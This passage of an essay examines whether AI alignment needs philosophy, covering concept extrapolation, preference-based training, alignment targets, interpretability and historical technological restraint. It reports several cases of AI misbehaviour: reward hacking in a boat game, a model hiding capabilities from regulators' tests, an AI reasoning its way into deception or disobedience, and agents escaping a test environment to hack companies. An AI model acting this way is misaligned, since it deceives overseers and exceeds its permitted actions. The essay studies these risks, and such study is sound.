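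Engineers can measure how reliable a system is, but they can't work out from that how much risk is acceptable. They can reply that other industries set limits without waiting for philosophers to agree. In 1986, the American nuclear regulator decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident, or roughly one chance in two million a year. Applied to human extinction, the same limit would forbid launching almost any superintelligence that people now know how to build. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at once is the better choice even if the risk is 90%. The limit and the model differ in which benefits and whose lives are counted, and better engineering would not remove that difference. A legislature could still choose a number by ordinary compromise, as it does for reactors and medicines, without first completing a theory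 of ethics.

The engineers therefore still have a good case when AI has intermediate ability, does work that people can check, and operates under reasonably fair laws. Carlsmith himself calls superintelligences with strange motives "extremely scary" and hopes that earlier systems will help researchers find a safer way to build superintelligence. Two months later, he argued that even those earlier systems would have to do some philosophy, because they must apply human concepts to cases that nobody has considered. For example, an AI ordered not to kill anyone may one day have to decide whether deleting a computer simulation of somebody's brain counts as killing.

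## The view that values and concepts are built into the technology

A developer who trains an AI to get people's consent before it acts has to rely on some idea of what consent is. The developer may never state this idea, and it may exist only in the training examples, but it still affects what the AI does in situations the examples don't cover. People who think some of the engineering is already philosophy argue that developers make choices like this all the time, mostly without noticing.

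### Consent for copied minds

Carlsmith starts from how philosophers work with concepts. They take a concept that works well enough in familiar cases, propose a general account of it and test the account on strange cases. If the result seems wrong, they can change the account or decide that their first reaction was mistaken. They hope to reach "reflective equilibrium", where general principles and judgements about cases fit together.

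For example, suppose a hospital can copy a person's mind into a computer. Anna agrees to take part in a painful experiment, and the hospital then makes a thousand copies of her mind and runs the experiment on them. Have the copies consented?

One principle is that consent passes to anyone who remembers giving it. Every copy remembers signing the form, so they have all consented. But Anna goes home and feels nothing, and it seems wrong that she can sign up a thousand others for pain. A second principle treats each copy as a separate person from the moment it starts running, so the hospital has to ask each one. This seems better, but the hospital could save a copy's state before asking for consent, then restart the copy and try a different wording whenever it refuses. If each wording has a 5% chance of getting a yes, sixty wordings will get at least one about 95% of the time. So the principle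 needs a further condition, perhaps that a refusal must be final.

This condition also counts against a salesman who rings an old man every evening until he gives in. Thinking about a strange case can change how someone judges an ordinary one. A person who had thought the salesman merely annoying might now think that the old man never really agreed.

Today's medical records would hardly help an AI choose between these principles. Real patients have one mind each and nobody can restart them, so the principles agree in almost every case on record. An AI that learned about consent from the records could have learned any of the principles. This is the problem of out-of-distribution generalization, and Carlsmith's central claim is that people use philosophy to deal with it when they extend their own concepts. Advanced AI will meet many more unfamiliar cases than people do, because it will know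 more, have more options and act in a world that AI has already changed.

Carlsmith does not assume that these questions have correct answers. For instance, there may be no single right way to extend existing morality to medical experiments on pigs. People may still care about extending it in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is. He therefore writes of "human-like" rather than correct philosophy, and thinks teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

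Wei Dai replied that people do philosophy in so many conflicting ways that much of it must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole range of traditions, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Some philosophers also distrust reflective equilibrium. Peter Singer objected in 1974 that it gives weight to moral judgements that may be left over from old prejudices.

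Carlsmith's argument shows that somebody has to reason carefully about concepts. Philosophers are one group with practice at this, but Anna's case does not show that a hospital needs professional philosophers. Judges extend concepts too. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the police had not entered the house. In 1967 it reversed itself and held that the constitutional protection covers people and not just places. Carlsmith would rather train AI on examples of people extending a principle while making a real decision than on the broad theoretical arguments of most academic papers.

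### Knowing what people would endorse, and doing it

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good at the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it does that sort of philosophy when it acts. The AI that runs Anna's hospital might have only the capability, so that it predicts exactly what most people would think about the restarts after a month of discussion but orders them anyway.

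He expects advanced AI to gain the capability eventually, since a superintelligence will understand human reasoning better than humans do. So he worries more about disposition. Reflection can also make an AI worse. An AI that starts out committed to honesty might reconsider, decide that honesty is overrated and begin to deceive people.

Training the disposition may be unusually hard because researchers get so little feedback on moral judgements. They can check forecasts against what happens and reward the better forecaster, but no later event shows that a moral judgement was correct. They can see whether people's moral opinions converge, but people can agree on something false.

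Carlsmith also thinks others exaggerate the importance of philosophy to AI safety. He had already argued that the worst behaviour is easy to recognize, and he adds that the hardest cases often matter least. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the features that make it a hard case probably also make it less valuable. People already get philosophical questions wrong all the time without catastrophe. A mistake is catastrophic only if it puts civilization on a worse path more or less permanently.

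His main example of such a mistake is manipulation. Nearly everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulative, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric. A superintelligence could predict how a listener will respond to almost anything it says, so in every conversation it would have to apply a concept that humans have not worked out. Often it could not just ask whether something would be manipulative, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. And if the AI knows that one description will make a person approve and another will make her object, it has to decide whether its choice of description is manipulative before it can ask her.

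Like Bostrom, Carlsmith would like to postpone most of the difficult philosophy until safe AI can help with it. The question of what counts as manipulation does not fit that plan well, because the AI helpers would already be in a position to manipulate the people they were helping. One reader answered that a world where this problem arises is "absurdly dangerous", and wondered whether Carlsmith really thinks a pause would be ideal but impossible. That question is fair, because the manipulation example is at least as good a reason to keep such systems away from people as it is to work on the concept.

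### Mistakes an obedient AI could help with

Dai makes a more pessimistic case. Suppose people ask an obedient AI to save them from death, and it offers to move everyone's mind into a computer. If the resulting programs are not conscious, everyone who accepts dies. Nobody notices, because the programs keep saying they feel wonderful. The AI has followed its instructions, and the mistake is about the nature of consciousness.

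Dai thinks that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many questions of this difficulty. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) he listed the ways he knew of in which things could still go well:

1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
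3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone stops technological progress before space colonization, for a long reflection.
5. AI systems obey their users, enough users care about philosophy, and nothing terrible happens before they find the answers.

He argued that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make something likely to go wrong on every route. The strength of this argument depends on how many questions matter and how many mistakes people can correct. If there are ten independent questions and a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is 35%. If people can repair nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of avoiding a permanent mistake rises to 90%.

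One reader called Dai's list an argument from lack of imagination, since other routes might exist. Another asked whether people need to solve philosophy well enough for a pretty good future or for the best possible one. Dai granted a significant chance of getting lucky but did not want to rely on it. A third reader thought the fifth route would probably work, because careful users could ask their AI to help them stay careful. Dai replied that an AI in a fast-moving world would have to ask its users about many things, and that the questions themselves might corrupt the users' values. Carlsmith reached much the same difficulty from the opposite direction seven years later.

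Dai also expects philosophical ability to lag behind other abilities. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI philosophy to the deformed hands that image generators used to draw. Good philosophy makes up a small part of the training data, as good pictures of hands did. But anyone can check a picture of a hand by counting the fingers, and a company that needs more pictures can take them. Philosophy has no comparable check or source of new data, and companies have less reason to pay for it than for programming. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as one would expect from Dai's comparison.

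A sceptical reader replied that people would notice if AI was bad at philosophy and would not hand power to it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that could not do mathematics. But people are worse at spotting bad philosophy than at spotting extra fingers in AI-generated images. Dai fears that companies will optimize AI to be persuasive, and that people will not know how to defend themselves against bad arguments that sound good. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, and suggests that machines can plausibly imitate whatever lets humans know things about philosophy.

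Even when people can judge the answers, alignment training might make an AI's philosophy worse. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai argues that nobody knows what values are, so a competent reasoner should be unsure whether serving humans is right. If there is an objective morality, for example, it may sometimes require an AI to disobey. Training that rewards complete loyalty could therefore teach an AI to avoid this line of thought or hide it. One reader suggested having one system do philosophical research and another follow instructions. A simpler answer is that doubt and loyalty often go together. A nurse can be unsure whether morality is objective and still follow the hospital's rules on consent. Dai's conflict is serious for an AI that acts on whatever moral theory it currently finds most convincing, which Carlsmith hopes to avoid building.

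Wei Dai has called humanity's shortage of competent philosophers a sign that civilization is not ready for advanced AI. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he compares companies that try to build aligned AI without professional philosophers to a company that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. The comparison is only partly convincing, because physicists agree on the theory a reactor needs and philosophers have no such agreement about value. One reader answered that philosophers have lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now makes their problems tractable. Another replied that translating the problems into computer science removes everything that made people care about them. Dai thinks that academic philosophy has faults, but that its problems are hard and that researchers who dismiss the professionals are too confident about doing the work themselves.

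Dai's more practical point is that decision makers may not see important problems. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists more than twenty problems, many of them philosophical, that he has tried to make clear to others. A company may decide to release a system because it has solved every safety problem its managers understand. If Dai is right, there are probably important problems that neither the managers nor their advisers understand, and the decision to release the system settles those too.

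### What a rater's click leaves out

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Henry Kissinger (2018), the former American secretary of state, compared AI with the printing press. He wrote that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology spread, but that his own time had produced "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". A writer for Boing Boing (2018) replied that Kissinger had mistaken a metaphor about the power of corporations for a prediction about machines. As the philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) reads the essay in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the technology that is replacing Enlightenment philosophy grew out of Enlightenment thought. If so, AI may already have a guiding philosophy that few people have examined.

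The ordinary way of training a chatbot gives some support to this. Human raters see two replies to the same question and click on the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

They train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem. Reply A praises the opening and points out that the ending is weak, while reply B is rude and gets the poem's subject wrong. Ruth and Omar both click on A, Ruth because it is honest and Omar because it is kind. If each reply gets one point or none for honesty and for kindness, and its score is a times honesty plus b times kindness, then A scores a + b and B scores zero. We can infer from the two clicks only that a + b is probably greater than zero.

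The next user, who is dying, asks whether a bad poem they wrote is good. Reply C scores a because it is honest but unkind, and reply D scores b because it is kind but dishonest. The chatbot will select a reply even though Ruth would choose C, Omar would choose D, and their earlier clicks were identical.

If developers collect more clicks on a case like this and 60% of raters choose C, the formula gives C a lead of about 0.41. It would give the same lead if every rater were torn and chose C six times out of ten. A chatbot trained hard enough to maximize the score will give reply C almost every time, even if four people in ten firmly object. Adding up preferences in this way is one answer to what to do when people disagree, and developers who use the formula adopt that answer, perhaps without having thought about the question.

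In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues looked for assumptions like these in 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not identify whose values they referred to. In addition, 87% used some form of utility maximization, which treats what people want as a single quantity to make as large as possible. Some researchers were open about the limits. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2022 that their method aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers.

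Smart and colleagues chose their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training with human feedback, so it is not surprising that most of the sample uses preferences. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the sample leaves out more recent work. The annotators agreed 86% of the time about whether a paper used preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time about whether it treated values as fixed or changing, only slightly better than chance. The survey is good evidence that this line of research rarely discusses what values are. It is weaker evidence about which theory the researchers hold, because a person can use a formula as a tool without believing that it describes human nature.

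Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI gave a reason for leaving the question aside when they wrote in 2023 that there was "No need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. This is the engineers' position from the previous section, and it may well be right about catastrophe. But Burns and colleagues still had to decide what to align the AI researcher with in the meantime.

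### Six things to align an AI with

Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at DeepMind, distinguishes six possible targets for that decision in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Suppose a man who has promised his family he will stop gambling asks an AI assistant for the best odds on tonight's match.

| Target | What the assistant tries to do | What it might do for the gambler |
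|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he literally says | Find the best odds, even on a site that never pays out |
| Expressed intentions | What he means | Find the best odds on a site that pays |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he wants | Offer more bets, since he usually clicks on them |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and well informed | Remind him of his promise |
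| Interests | What is best for him | Refuse, and help him save the money |
| Values | What is morally right | Consider his family as well |

Every target has problems. An AI that follows instructions may take them too literally, as Mickey Mouse's broom did. A real AI made a similar mistake in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. It learned to play by maximizing its score, so it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. *Position* (2024) lists Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences: people want things that harm them, want to control how others behave, and adapt their wants to bad circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, although developers still rely heavily on preferences. An assistant that pursues the gambler's interests may treat him like a child, and one that pursues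 values needs somebody to choose them.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that most alignment research considers a single person giving instructions. A gambler and his wife, for example, might want different things from an AI. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality. This is a stronger reason to involve voters and legislators than philosophers, who can describe the options but have no special right to choose among them.

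Gabriel also questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and later load in whatever values people like. Holders of this view sometimes infer that philosophical questions can wait, but the technical methods may favour some values over others. For example, an agent that learns by maximizing reward resembles a utilitarian, who tries to produce as much happiness as possible. It is less clear how to give such an agent respect for rights, which forbid some actions even when they would produce more of what it maximizes. Some researchers at MIRI tried to soften the maximizing with "quantilizers", which treat all actions in a top tier as equally good instead of always looking for the best one.

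Part of this argument has weakened since 2020. Gabriel doubted that most artificial agents could understand reasons well enough to follow a moral theory like Kant's, but language models now discuss reasons fluently. Method and values are still linked wherever developers train with a single score.

Learning from people does not avoid the choice either. If an AI copies a moral expert, somebody has to pick the expert, and if it learns from everybody's behaviour, somebody has to decide whether to include sociopaths. Developers who ignore these questions still answer them when they choose the data. The choice is necessary because, as Gabriel argues following Hume, a record of what people do or believe cannot by itself show what anyone ought to do, since people can be mistaken.

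### Looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field depends on concepts philosophers have long studied, even though it looks like a purely empirical science.

AI researchers often explain a model in terms of its "features". The word can refer to something in the network, such as a pattern of activity across many neurons, or to something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. On a road sign, the painted metal is the vehicle and the speed limit is the content. The question of what a model represents is therefore separate from the question of which parts of it do the representing.

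It is hard to establish what a pattern inside a model represents. A pattern that becomes active whenever a model is shown a cat might represent cats, or cat-shaped things. Similarly, a pattern that becomes active when a model is given a true sentence might represent truth, or only what most people believe. The two match on most sentences, so a lie detector that relied on the pattern could pass every ordinary test but fail on a true sentence that most people disbelieve.

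Many researchers also assume that a network has one correct division into parts. They look for the parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few components from a long list. They choose the length of the list. A short list might have one component for dogs, while a longer one has separate components for puppies, guide dogs and dogs in cartoons. This is called feature splitting, and researchers often take it as a sign that they have not yet found the true features.

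Williams and colleagues think there may be no single true list of a model's components. A biologist can study an animal, its organs, its cells or the molecules in them, and no level is the only real one. They suggest judging a division by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and change what a model does. This standard is sensible, but it does not make every list equally good. If two lists lead to different predictions about what will happen when researchers switch off a component, at least one prediction is wrong. How finely researchers divide a model can also matter for safety, because a team that finds one component for deception and switches it off may have left thirty others running.

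A team looking for deception in a model first needs to define it. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Lying means asserting something one does not believe, so a footballer who feints deceives without lying, and a novelist writes false sentences without lying or deceiving. These definitions require beliefs and intentions, and whether models have any is controversial. A looser definition could count any output that predictably misleads users, but researchers could then find deception by watching the users and would have less reason to look inside the model.

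Williams and colleagues describe three mechanisms that researchers might find. One detects a regulator's tests and hides the model's ability to write malware. Another holds back the home addresses of public figures. The last withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and tells her to go to hospital. All three conceal information, but only the first should clearly be removed. The standard definition of deception helps distinguish these cases, since refusing to give an address need not make anyone believe anything false. But ethics is still needed to decide whether the person had a right to the information.

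### The demand for a track record

Williams and colleagues answer six objections, the most important of which is "Prove it!" They answer it by pointing out that influential research on causes inside neural networks cites philosophers such as David Lewis and James Woodward. These citations are weak evidence, because scientists often cite work they didn't need.

The search for beliefs inside models is a better example, because a philosophical criterion led directly to an improved experiment. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a detector on a model's internal activity to tell true sentences from false ones, and presented the result as evidence that the model knows when it is lying. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that detectors of this kind failed on new types of sentence. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce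 behaviour that fits. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new sets of sentences and changed the model's internal states to see whether its answers changed accordingly.

Any careful machine learning researcher would probably have noticed that the detector failed on new sentences, since Levinstein and Herrmann found this by ordinary testing. The requirement that a belief must do something is more clearly philosophical, but the history of simultaneous invention suggests that somebody else would have thought of it before long.

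Another objection is that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues agree that these researchers can contribute, but say that doing philosophy well takes training and knowledge of the literature, and that outsiders find it easier to question a field's assumptions. Most of the group work at a centre for the philosophy of AI, so they have a stake in this answer, though it is also an ordinary argument for dividing labour. They concede that too few philosophers understand the technology, and recommend jointly supervising students and placing philosophers in residence at research groups.

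They also accept that the worry about armchair theorizing applies to some philosophy. A reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) took this worry further, arguing that people reason badly in long abstract chains and that building a company had cleared up more of his confusions than reading would have. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had answered that way. The reader's reply was mostly about decision making and his own values, rather than topics like consciousness or consent.

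Philosophers have their best record so far in research on whether language models can introspect, where ideas can be tested against evidence. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model might get them right by knowing a lot about language models in general. He then worked with interpretability researchers on a test of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Later, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted artificial states into models and asked whether they noticed. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald argued that Lindsey's results show that models can detect that something has changed, but don't show that they have direct access to what changed. A company that missed this difference might trust a model's account of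 its own motives when the model could tell only that something inside it was unusual.

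## Whether ideas about values have steered technologies before

If technology and competition decide everything, no society should give up a useful technology for long because of a moral argument. History can test this prediction, but many famous examples of restraint are weak evidence, because nobody had much to gain from the technology anyway. A strong example would meet three conditions:

1. People could build the technology, and somebody stood to gain a lot from it.
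2. Somebody made a moral or conceptual argument for holding back before people decided to do so.
3. Nothing else, such as cost, legal liability or lack of demand, would have been enough to stop them.

Other causes are hard to rule out, because people who give up a technology usually have several reasons. Some of those reasons also depend on values. For instance, engineers can estimate how dangerous a technology is, but someone still has to judge who may impose that danger on whom.

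### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Joining DNA from different species then became much easier, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

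As far as anyone knows, biologists observed the moratorium, although the experiments were feasible and could have made a biologist's career. The objection also came before any accident. But the scientists had other motives too. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable if somebody fell ill, and many feared that legislators would write stricter rules if scientists wrote none. Holding back also required little sacrifice, since the moratorium lasted about seven months and no company yet had a product to lose. So Asilomar is good evidence that a warning can delay a technology briefly and make it safer, but it is very little evidence of what happens when restraint requires a large sacrifice.

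### Cloned and edited children

Dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies after Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018.

One rival explanation is that cloning works badly. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die young. But cattle breeders put up with such losses, and some owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog. The same failure rate would horrify doctors at a fertility clinic, because people think a child's suffering matters far more than a calf's. The doctors would also fear lawsuits, but courts award large damages for injuring a child partly because of the same moral view.

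Lack of demand is a better rival explanation. Most couples who want a child related to them can have one in other ways. The United States has no federal law against cloning a baby, and nobody seems to have done it there either. The more philosophical objections, such as the fear that a clone would grow up in the shadow of somebody else's life, may have made little difference.

Heritable gene editing came closer to testing whether ideas about values can steer a technology. The organizers of an international summit agreed in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly approved. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing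 it on by washing his sperm.

A consensus among scientists could not stop one person with a modest laboratory. But the experiment gave China no advantage that other countries felt they had to match. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans, Russia's health ministry called them premature. By the end of 2025 no other scientist had announced an edited child, though American investors had begun to fund companies that hoped to make embryo editing safe enough to sell. Demand is low for now, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. If editing could reliably make children more intelligent, many more parents would want it, and governments might start to worry about falling behind.

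### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons bring a huge military advantage, so restraint about them is better evidence than restraint about cloning. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British navy to keep it secret. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, he asked physicists in America and France not to publish measurements that could help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and his colleagues then published too.

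Secrecy worked better in 1940, when more physicists could see the danger. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

Szilard's fear of a German bomb also led him to help write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research. The same judgement about what mattered therefore made him try to slow Germany's work and speed up America's. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, Szilard and 69 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. Truman probably never saw the petition.

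Restraint lasted longer once governments had agreed on rules and inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built.

Self-interest explains much of this. Many countries relied on American protection, and Taiwan and South Korea gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. Sweden had the engineers and the uranium to build a bomb, and its military wanted one, but a public campaign on moral grounds helped turn the governing party against it. A bomb would also have taken money from Sweden's conventional forces, and Swedish planners expected some American help in a war. The campaign probably mattered, though nobody can show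 that Sweden would have built the bomb without it.

Inspections also weaken the competitive mechanism that Dafoe describes. They can assure a government, as the moral argument alone could not, that its neighbour is not building a bomb, so it has less reason to build one as a precaution.

### Experiments on people

In 1972 a journalist revealed that US government doctors had watched syphilis progress in about 400 Black men in Alabama for forty years and left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure. In 1974 Congress set up a commission on research ethics and required review boards for much federally funded research. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp drafted much of the commission's *Belmont Report*, published in 1979, which sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to get informed consent, beneficence requires them to weigh the risks against the benefits,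 and justice requires them to choose their subjects fairly. The US government based its 1981 research rules largely on the commission's work.

Research without consent was feasible and often useful to researchers, so they gave something up. But the scandal might have produced similar rules without philosophers, and Congress acted five years before the report appeared.

The history of the Nuremberg Code gives reason to doubt that principles have much effect on their own. American judges wrote the Code in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, and its first principle is that the subject's consent is essential. Yet the U.S. Public Health Service continued its Tuskegee syphilis study in Alabama, whose subjects had not given informed consent, for another 25 years. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained in 1966, but officials let the study go on until he took the story to the press.

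On the other hand, the story caused a scandal only because readers thought doctors must not treat people this way. The doctors had published their results in medical journals for decades with little protest. The reports changed nothing until they reached people who judged them differently and had the power to act.

### A code of ethics without enforcement

Software developers have a code of ethics too, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but they rarely have to answer to a review board. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code affects what developers say they would do. They asked 63 students and 105 professionals to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and showed them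 a short version. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered questions about eleven dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any answer, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 would have written software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Among students, the figures were 5 of 29 and 7 of 34.

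This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing principles will change an industry, but the experiment was small, with two groups of about fifty professionals. On a single question, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, and nobody's job was at stake. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

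Knowing about an actual case may matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to such stories might work better than a code. But they did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow news about engineering scandals may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

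### Warnings that sped AI up

Ideas can steer a technology without restraining it, and some warnings about AI seem to have sped up its development. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Elon Musk recommended it that August and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Early in 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book "the best thing I've seen on this topic". That May, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He concluded that somebody other than Google should do it first. They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity as a whole.

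Altman's reasoning combined Bostrom's warning with the determinists' view that somebody will build the technology anyway. If a dangerous technology is inevitable, anyone who expects to be more careful than the competition has a reason to build it first. But each new careful competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and Bostrom had warned about such races in the book.

Musk also says that Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humans from digital minds, and that this quarrel helped persuade him to start a rival, OpenAI. If his account is accurate, a disagreement about which beings count morally was one reason the company that later released ChatGPT exists.

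Yudkowsky's warnings had a similar effect, according to Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Altman thought Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

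Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company that was supposed to be safer. Amodei describes the plan as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and that even the best of these practices are still woefully inadequate.

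Commercial interest explains part of the acceleration. Neural networks outperformed other methods of recognizing images in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book appeared. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Large companies would very likely have built systems like these eventually.

Profit doesn't explain well why people founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015 to develop a technology they considered dangerous. Founders may exaggerate their noble motives, which help with recruitment, but Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings came first, and OpenAI's founders cited them at the time. OpenAI later released the chatbot that started the present race. The warnings probably affected when powerful AI arrived and who built it more than whether anyone would build it, and they worked against their authors'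 purpose.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

In 2026 some of the same companies began asking for help to slow down. This is a harder test than Asilomar of whether ideas can steer a technology, because AI is extremely profitable and a company that holds back could lose its lead.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI company employees asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The 1,171 signatories listed on the statement include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow AI down if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

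They feared that something like Good's intelligence explosion could escape human control. They also accepted much of the determinists' account of competition, writing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. But they thought coordination could remove this pressure, which the determinists generally treat as fixed.

A rival explanation is that events persuaded people where arguments had not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several alarming events from the months before the letter. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

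The comparison with 2023 supports this explanation. That March, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares experimenting on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

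But the incident at OpenAI did little economic damage and hurt nobody, as Amodei acknowledges. He considers it alarming because a more capable group of agents with similar motives might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. A reader has to accept this argument about future systems to find the incident so frightening. As with the syphilis study, the incident probably mattered because people already had a way of judging it.

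The letter has so far changed what companies say more than what they do. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace AI. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline might become part of the international effort the signatories wanted, but nothing suggests that the letter caused it.

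Amodei went further in an essay on September 12. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours.

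The companies may have had selfish reasons for this agreement. Berkowitz suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a harsher crackdown shortly before an election, when Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

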